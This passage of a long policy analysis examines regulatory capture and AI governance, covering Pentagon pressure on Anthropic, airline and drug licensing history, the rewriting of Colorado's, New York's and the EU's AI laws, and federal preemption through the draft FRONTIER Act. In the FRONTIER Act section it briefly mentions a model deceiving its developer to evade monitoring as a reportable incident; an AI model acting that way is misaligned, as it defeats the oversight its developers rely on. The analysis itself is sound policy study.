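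Concern about reliability would explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. It is also odd to keep negotiating with a suspected saboteur, or to threaten to compel its supplies. These actions look more like bargaining tactics. This was conversion, because officials took laws written mainly to counter hostile infiltration and used them against an American company in a contract dispute.

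The tactic could also affect safety. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that developers will build fewer safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

American aviation is the clearest example of using licences to exclude competitors. A 1938 law required airlines to hold a federal certificate to fly passengers between states. The airlines' trade association had lobbied for the law, which gave certificates to the major airlines already flying. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) soon took over issuing certificates. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start new major airlines and approved none.

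The Civil Aeronautics Board sometimes refused applications, in effect, by delaying them. World Airways applied in 1967 to offer cheap flights between the coasts. After more than six years, the board dismissed the application because the evidence was out of date.

From 1958 a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated safety, so safety does not explain this record. Airlines that flew only within one state did not need the board's approval, so their fares allow a rough comparison. In 1974 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while one from Boston to Washington, about 60 miles longer, cost $41.67. The large airlines replied that California had better weather and busier routes, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

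Keeping out new competitors did not make the existing airlines especially profitable. They could not compete on price, so they flew more often with emptier planes and served better meals, which used up much of the extra revenue. Congress had also told the board to promote the industry as well as regulate it, so by Carpenter's statutory benchmark the board was at least partly doing its job.

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that drew attention to airline fares. Consumer groups and free-market economists together pushed for deregulation. Most of the major airlines opposed it, though United came to support it. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to lead the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, and Kahn began approving discounts and new routes before Congress changed the law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the board's control over routes and fares, and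 the board closed at the end of 1984. In this case, coalitional drift ended an arrangement that had served passengers badly for decades.

### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar power to refuse, but drug companies have found it harder to capture. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) attributes this largely to the agency's concern for its reputation. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly declined to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The episode made the FDA famous for caution, and Congress gave it more power in 1962. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, doctors, scientists and members of Congress can see who made the mistake, so its officials have strong reasons to resist a company that wants a lenient decision.

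In a 2004 article, Carpenter also showed how established companies can benefit from licensing without capturing the regulator. The first drugs for a disease tend to get quick decisions because patients have no alternative and press for approval. Later drugs are less urgent, so their makers wait longer. Slower decisions for newcomers are therefore weak evidence of capture. The CAB's record is much stronger evidence, because the board approved no new major airline for decades and had no safety reason for refusing.

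Concern for its reputation biases the FDA toward caution, because the public notices people injured by an approved drug but rarely those who died waiting for one. AIDS activists drew attention to such deaths in the late 1980s, and the FDA sped up its reviews. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues later found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems than other drugs. Concern for reputation does not always make the FDA cautious. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its outside experts.

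Concern for their reputations can restrain officials only if outsiders can see their decisions. The Commerce Department's approvals of chip sales stayed confidential for months, so the officials responsible had less reason to fear that a bad approval would hurt their reputations.

### Should governments license AI developers?

In May 2023, Sam Altman called for a licensing agency and Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent licensing body. The main argument for licensing is that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it, and no fine would compensate for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth.

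Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford replied that year in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which examined licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing. They found two ways in which a rule can be misaligned. It may not match the harm it is meant to prevent, as when a licence for large models does nothing about a small model that discriminates in hiring. Its goals may also conflict. For example, making a model more private can make it harder to check for bias. They also doubted that government had the technical standards and staff that licensing would need, and saw more promise in requiring companies to report harmful incidents.

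Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* makes a more political case. Ball expects professions to lobby a central regulator. They might, for instance, ask it to require a licensed human to review AI advice. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also expects Congress to underfund a regulator even if both parties support it, citing the bureau that handles chip export licences, which was short of money and using outdated computer systems.

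One reply is that politicians can pressure AI companies without a licensing agency. The United States had no licence for AI developers in 2026, and the terms of the voluntary pre-release review created that June ruled one out. Officials still used export law to bargain with Nvidia and procurement law to press Anthropic. Ball himself joined a brief supporting Anthropic. A licensing statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might restrain officials better than an old security law with a loose definition.

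But written limits still have to be enforced. The 2010 law required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Judge Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had done either, but her final ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic could keep selling to other customers in the meantime, whereas a developer that loses its licence may be unable to sell anything.

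Licensing is easiest to justify for the few models that could cause irreversible, large-scale harm, because preventing one disaster could outweigh a good deal of political abuse. For harms that courts and fines can deal with afterwards, licensing gives officials a lot of bargaining power but adds little safety.

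## Laws rewritten between passage and enforcement: Colorado, New York and the European Union

Officials pressured Nvidia and Anthropic with laws that were already in force. A new AI law, by contrast, usually gives companies months or years to prepare, and opponents can use that time to change it before anyone has to obey it. Colorado, New York and the European Union have all rewritten major AI laws during this preparation period.

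### Why the gap helps opponents

Before a law takes effect, nobody knows what compliance will cost. Companies supply many of the forecasts, which critics can dispute but cannot check against experience. The people the law would protect are also hard to organize at this stage. Job applicants, for example, do not know whether software will reject them unfairly, and none has yet won an appeal under the law, which would give them a reason to defend it.

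Companies also gain most from repeal before they have spent money on compliance. If a law costs a company $8 million to prepare for and $2 million a year after that, repeal before the company prepares saves it $18 million over the first five years, while repeal just afterwards saves $10 million. A company that has already paid may even want to keep the law as a barrier to new competitors, as Viscusi thought the textile firms did with the cotton dust limits.

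Officials often write the detailed guidance after a law passes. Until they finish, opponents can truthfully say that companies do not know what the law requires.

Delay also needs fewer committed opponents than repeal does. In a hypothetical legislature of 100, 35 members want to repeal a law, 30 want to amend it and 35 want to keep it. A repeal bill gets 35 votes, but a delay can get 65 because the members who want amendments need time to write them. The same majority can vote for another delay a year later.

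The gap between passage and enforcement benefits the public too, since legislators can correct a mistake before companies spend money complying with it. An approaching start date also puts pressure on opponents, who will face the strict version if talks fail.

Comparing each change with the defect legislators cited for it helps distinguish correction from capture. A vague duty is a reason to define the duty, and a missing technical standard is a reason to postpone the requirements that depend on it. A cut that goes further than the defect requires needs another explanation, which may be industry influence or a change of mind among legislators.

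### Colorado

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law regulating software that makes, or is a substantial factor in, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The House approved it 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it but urged industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

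Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) says he was worried about high costs for businesses and for state and local government. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* reports that there were more than 150 lobbyists and four rival bills, one of which would have repealed the law entirely.

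Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, announced a compromise with business, consumer, labour and education groups. It would have simplified the law's disclosures and changed the liability of developers and deployers, the businesses that use the software. The deal collapsed overnight. Rodriguez said on the Senate floor that technology companies would rather go back to the 2024 law. The Business Software Alliance replied that the deal "fell short" (Kiowa County Press). Legislators then postponed the law to 30 June 2026. The vote was 32 to 2 in the Senate and, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025), 48 to 14 in the House.

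Preferring a strict law to a milder compromise makes sense for companies if they expect another chance to change the strict law before it applies, and these companies got that chance.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, arguing among other things that the law violated free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department, which had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, joined the suit two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) objected in its press release that the law made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April the court approved an agreement under which the state would not enforce the law for the time being. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

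The following comparison of duties is based on the texts of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Deployers' internal checks | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessments | Keep records for three years |
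| Reports to the attorney general | Discrimination, within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | The software's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
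| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that find and fix it themselves and follow a recognized risk framework | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

The replacement had wide support. At its first hearing, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition, and the state's technology and hospital associations testified in favour, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Two union groups, Consumer Reports and the Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments, and the summary lists nobody as opposed. Rodriguez, who sponsored the bill, told CBS News that the 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The bill passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

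This makes it hard to explain the rewrite as simple capture. A change of majority doesn't explain it either, because Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship throughout. The lawsuits cannot explain why legislators wanted changes, because Polis had asked for them two years earlier and a bipartisan committee had since recommended them (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). They may explain how quickly the changes passed. They also make civil rights groups' support weaker evidence that the new law is better, since the alternative was a law the state had just agreed not to enforce.

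Several provisions fit well with the view that the rewrite was a correction. The 2024 law covered software output that was "capable of altering" a decision, while the new one requires that the output actually affect the outcome. A lender can use its federal notice to satisfy the state law if the notice contains what both require. Some changes strengthen the law. A human reviewer must be trained, must have authority to overrule the decision and must not simply defer to the software. Neither a developer nor a deployer can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

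Dropping the impact assessments is harder to explain as a correction. A rejected applicant will learn that software was involved, but cannot tell from one rejection whether it turns down older applicants twice as often as younger ones. Finding out would mean comparing the groups, which the new law does not require anyone to do. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). No company ever had to complete an assessment under the original law, so it is unknown whether they were too expensive. If they were, legislators could have required shorter or less frequent ones.

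Developers also appear to have gained from waiting. Rodriguez's 2025 bill, as introduced, would have made developers and deployers jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full amount from either. Under the 2026 law, a developer is liable only for its own share of the fault, and only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. Hospitals gained a wider exemption. The 2024 law exempted them only for certain low-risk recommendations that a clinician had to act on, while the 2026 law exempts them from most duties except in employment decisions.

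The replacement applies from 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the April agreement also covers any law that replaced the 2024 law. Once the attorney general adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for its first year of work on the law, enough to fund two-fifths of one post.

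The rules could still make the law stricter. Byte Back (2026) reports that the attorney general's August draft extends duties to "midstream" developers, who come between the original developer and the deployer, and sets detailed standards for human review.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act addresses catastrophes involving the most advanced models. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the effort to rewrite it began before the governor signed it.

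By custom, New York's legislators do not send a bill to the governor until the governor asks for it. MultiState explains that the request for a controversial bill may not come until the end of the year, and that the governor can then negotiate "chapter amendments", which are changes the legislature passes after the governor signs the bill. Companies that lost in the legislature therefore had six months to persuade the governor.

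Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite of the bill, according to City & State New York (2025). Legislators at first refused, then won back some of their provisions. On 19 December Hochul signed the original text on condition that the legislature amend it, writing that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
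|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train such models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one, publish it with redactions and give it to the state | Publish a safety framework, as in California |
| Release | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
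| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Regulator | Attorney general | Also a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

Hochul had a strong position because the alternative to her version was probably no law. New York legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they almost never do. Like the voter in Callander and Martin's model, they were rational to accept any offer better than the default. They did better than the model predicts, perhaps because Hochul also wanted a law she could take credit for.

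Hochul's complaint about specificity applies best to the ban on release. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a decision worth billions of dollars, and a developer could not know in advance how a court would apply it. But legislators could have defined the standard, for example by listing test results that would block a release. Instead they removed the ban, so the law requires developers to describe their precautions but sets no minimum for them.

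Matching California's definitions is also a reasonable correction, because companies can then prepare one set of documents for both states. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations may cost less than $100 million. The new definition of a covered model includes such a run, which the original law would have missed. However, the revenue condition exempts laboratories with no sales from the main duties, as in California. The original law covered them if they spent enough on training.

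Of all the changes, the lower penalties best fit the capture reading. Specificity does not explain them, because a fine of $10 million is no vaguer than one of $1 million. The lower fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. It matches California's maximum for a first violation, but two states can share definitions without sharing fines. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, though that does not show which changes the industry obtained.

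The new office is hard to explain as industry capture. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's powers to make and enforce rules as broad, and the original bill included no comparable office. Legislators also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days.

### The European Union

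The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device, were due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. These rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models above the 10^25 threshold.

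The EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as sufficient accuracy and training data suited to the system's purpose. Technical standards are supposed to turn these requirements into procedures and tests. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers. Without a standard, the company has to work out its own method and hope that regulators accept it.

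In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organizations, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be "no stop the clock", but on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. Days earlier, 127 civil society groups and unions had condemned the package as a historic rollback of digital rights.

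The Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with final dates in case they never were. The Parliament and the member states wanted certainty, so they made the final dates the start dates. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems built into products until 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026). Fixed dates stop late standards from causing an open-ended delay, but companies also need not comply sooner if the standards are finished early.

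The final text, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. As the deadline approached, the bill became harder for legislators to reject, because rejecting it would have let the old duties start without standards. Legislators still won concessions. The regulation adds bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material. It also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies with generative systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to label their output so that machines can detect it, two months less than the Commission had proposed.

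### Who writes the European standards

JTC 21, the committee responsible for the AI standards, consists mainly of experts sent by national standards bodies. Their employers usually pay for their time, which makes it easier for large companies to take part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society. European consumer and union organizations can attend and comment but cannot vote.

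The companies that benefited from the delay also helped write the standards whose lateness justified it. They could have slowed the work down, but there is no public evidence that they did. Many companies that sell high-risk systems want standards, because the presumption of compliance reduces their legal risk. The standards could also be late because the committee works by consensus among many countries, and because the Commission sent its request a year before the Act was final, so the experts started work on a text that was still changing.

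The Commission could instead have written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are late. Following these gives the same presumption of compliance, but writing them would have taken time and technical staff. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and these were still in draft at the time of the final Omnibus (Paul, Weiss, 2026). If unfinished preparation justifies delay, the people doing the preparation can postpone a law without meaning to, and governments that dislike the law have little reason to hurry them.

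The missing standards are a good reason to postpone developers' technical duties, such as those on data quality and accuracy, but a poor reason to postpone the rest. The Omnibus also delays employers' duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and public bodies' duty to assess how such a system could affect people's rights. Neither duty needs a technical standard, but both require knowing which systems are high-risk, so the missing guidelines partly justify the delay.

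The delay also has a permanent effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are not exempt but have until 2030 to comply. A hiring tool first sold in 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable but may never have to under the new one.

The companies got most of what they asked for in their letter, but they may not have been the only cause of the delay, because the Commission's leaders were moving in the same direction for their own reasons. Birhane and colleagues point out that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen went from calling for simplification to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025, and they see this as part of a pattern of capture. The shift could equally reflect a sincere belief that Europe's economy was falling behind, and nothing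 the Commission has published settles the question.

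## Federal preemption: moving authority over AI away from the states

Legislators in Colorado and New York voted to change their own states' AI laws. Congress can override such laws in every state at once through preemption, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress, the White House and a bipartisan pair of House members have all tried to preempt state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute doing so.

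### How preemption works

A federal statute can preempt expressly, by describing the state laws it overrides. Where a statute is silent, courts can still find implied preemption if a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if federal rules are so thorough that they leave states no room, as with radiation safety at nuclear plants. A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress, and a president cannot do so by order alone.

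Preemption can set a floor or a ceiling. A floor, such as the federal minimum wage, lets states require more but not less, so it is a form of layering. A ceiling displaces state law because it voids stricter state rules as well.

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the losing side in a political fight has a reason to move it to a larger arena. A trade association with a 90% chance of defeating a bill in any one state would have only about a 0.5% chance of defeating it in all 50, if the fights were independent. Losing in California alone might be enough to affect models nationwide, because a developer will rarely train a separate model for one state. In 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, Broadband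 Breakfast reports.

A single act of Congress would override AI rules in every state, and the Senate's 60-vote requirement would then make it hard to repeal. Hacker's example of drift was also a preemption clause, passed in 1974, that shielded employers' health plans from state regulation. Groups that want stricter rules also turn to Congress, as civil rights campaigners did in the 1960s because they could not win in southern legislatures.

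### The moratorium and the executive order

The first attempt at preemption would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. A clause in a 2025 budget bill, quoted by Hung (2026), would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban applied to laws on hiring software as well as frontier models. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, but their provisions must concern money, so senators tied the ban to broadband grants. The Senate removed it 99 to 1 after Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support.

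Senator Blackburn objected to some forms of preemption, but a proposal from her office would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, in return for federal duties on those developers.

Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (November 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, which few members of Congress want to vote against. That attempt failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

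President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme's funding. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The funding condition is open to a similar objection, because the power to attach conditions to federal grants belongs mainly to Congress.

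In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement would treat a law like Colorado's original AI Act as impliedly preempted wherever the law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The executive order had suggested the argument that a state requires deception, which federal law forbids, when it makes a developer alter an AI system's truthful output. EPIC responded that the FTC cannot preempt state law. Policy statements are not legally binding, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

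Executive action can still pressure states without preempting their laws, as with the Justice Department's part in the Colorado lawsuit and the White House letter opposing Utah's HB 286.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the preemption would cover a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized",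 a term the draft did not distinguish from preemption.

In return, the largest developers would have had federal duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the main duties closely tracked the state laws. OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy recent and pending state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. A developer that already complied with those laws would have to change little, and states could not pass stricter ones.

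Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is just a moratorium. She wanted preemption to expire in December 2029 so that Congress would have to review its work, which it has never had to do with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's audit and transparency duties would also have lapsed after three years. Supporters of preemption and supporters of those duties would therefore both have had something to lose if Congress failed to act.

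Two technology trade associations, including the Business Software Alliance, supported the draft. Critics included several consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Of the 203 state legislators who signed the June letter against the freeze, 104 were Democrats and 98 were Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

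### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills plus a separate safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The table follows the text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers only companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers to its left.

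| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Any | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly compliance audit | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

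This proposal is stricter in several ways than the state laws it would replace. Its main duties would apply at a far lower revenue threshold than in California or New York, although a laboratory with no sales would still be exempt. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Reportable incidents would include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if that seriously raises the risk of a catastrophe. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

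The yearly audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate, and report at least every six months. It would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time, so the company's managers could not hold them back as Boeing's did. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could order a repeat assessment to check the findings, somewhat like the repeat readings in Gujarat. But the developer still chooses and pays both the auditor and the IVO. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

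The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the bill requires considering gains in efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. If that count includes all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the bill's does, the bill would not require reports on those models.

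State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties, but not while the US attorney general is suing the same company over the same violations. A later administration that wanted to protect a developer could block state lawsuits by suing first and pursuing the case gently.

### Section 9(b)

As introduced, the preemption clause, Section 9(b), would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. It left alone general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and the states' own purchasing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

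This was much narrower than the June draft, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president pointed out that the three-year limit had disappeared, so the preemption would be permanent. It would also start immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop.

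The bill's deadlines support the second complaint. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the under secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on the work, and the licensing rules alone could take six months. In the meantime, Illinois could no longer enforce its yearly audits.

The wording could also reach further than the sponsors intended. The clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including companies with no federal duties. Its sections on disclosure and audits refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models, so a state could argue that it may still regulate smaller models. But the section on incident reports covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", so a developer might use it to challenge a state law that requires reports of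 injuries caused by a medical chatbot. The word "new" is also unclear. California could argue that a duty it imposed in 2025 is not new, although Trahan's summary suggests the opposite.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill in which Section 9(b) sets a floor. State laws more protective than the federal one would stand, and weaker ones would give way. The full text is not yet public, but the likely effect is clear in most cases:

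| State rule | As introduced in July | With the November change |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Void | Gives way to the federal 72 hours |
| A future state deadline of 24 hours | Void | Stands |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Void as soon as the bill becomes law | Probably stand, at least until federal audits begin |
| A future state rule that assigns auditors at random | Void | Stands if it counts as more protective |

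The July clause would have prevented any state from trying the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. Under the November clause, the same federal duties would protect people in states with no AI law, while other states could still go further.

The change also altered the bargain, because preemption was much of what Republicans and industry got in return for federal audits. Under a floor, companies would have new federal duties on top of the state ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats had less reason to accept a ceiling once they were about to control the agenda. They still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill will also expire with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce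 it.

### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set a rule for people who have no vote there. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign spies that states lack. Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's HB 286 and opposes broad preemption, told a panel in December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

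State requirements can also conflict. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the same panel that some laws require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use to do so. Preemption can even keep states from undoing a federal reform. The 1978 law that deregulated airlines barred states from regulating fares and routes for this reason.

Conflict between state laws is a weaker argument for a federal ceiling on frontier safety laws, however. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours satisfies both New York and California, and the two states' safety frameworks are meant to match. A threshold of 10^26 operations also exempts nearly all start-ups and open-source developers. Ball, who has drafted his own preemption statute, argues that a patchwork of state rules especially hurts these groups. Differences among state laws on chatbots, hiring or privacy probably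 cost small companies more, and the FRONTIER Act leaves most of those laws in place.

Supporters of preemption also cite a November 2025 CCIA estimate that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as CCIA assumes, and tax revenue fell in proportion, the saving would be about $320 billion. If it had no effect on adoption, the saving would be $39 billion. The estimate doesn't measure what it costs companies to comply with state laws.

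### The case for leaving states free to act

States have passed AI safety laws while Congress has passed none, so a federal ceiling would remove existing protections in exchange for federal duties that officials still have to put into practice. If those duties proved weak, no state could add to them, and a minority of senators could block Congress from strengthening them. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of a temporary freeze. Broadband Breakfast reports that state legislators also said in their June letter that companies would use even a limited preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

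States can also try different rules. Illinois requires audits, California is licensing auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them, and New York has created an office with power to make rules. Comparing these approaches could show which finds more problems. The comparison will be rough, because the same few companies are subject to all three laws and may follow the strictest everywhere. To address the patchwork problem, Butler proposes that Congress adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard, which would give companies more uniform rules without weakening any state's protections.

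### Cigarette warnings

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the FTC adopted a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. Congress replaced the rule in 1965 with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which required a mild warning on packets ("Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health"). The act also barred the FTC and the states from requiring any other health statement on packets, or any health statement in advertisements. The journalist Elizabeth Drew gave an account of this in "The Quiet Victory of the Cigarette Lobby", published in *The Atlantic* that year.

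The ban on advertising rules expired in July 1969. By then federal regulators had proposed to take cigarette advertisements off the air, and California's Senate had voted to ban them in print as well. Congress then passed a law that ended radio and television advertising from January 1971 and strengthened the warning. It also permanently barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. The expiry date did prompt Congress to legislate again, as Trahan hoped hers would, but the new law also gave the industry a broader limit on state regulation.

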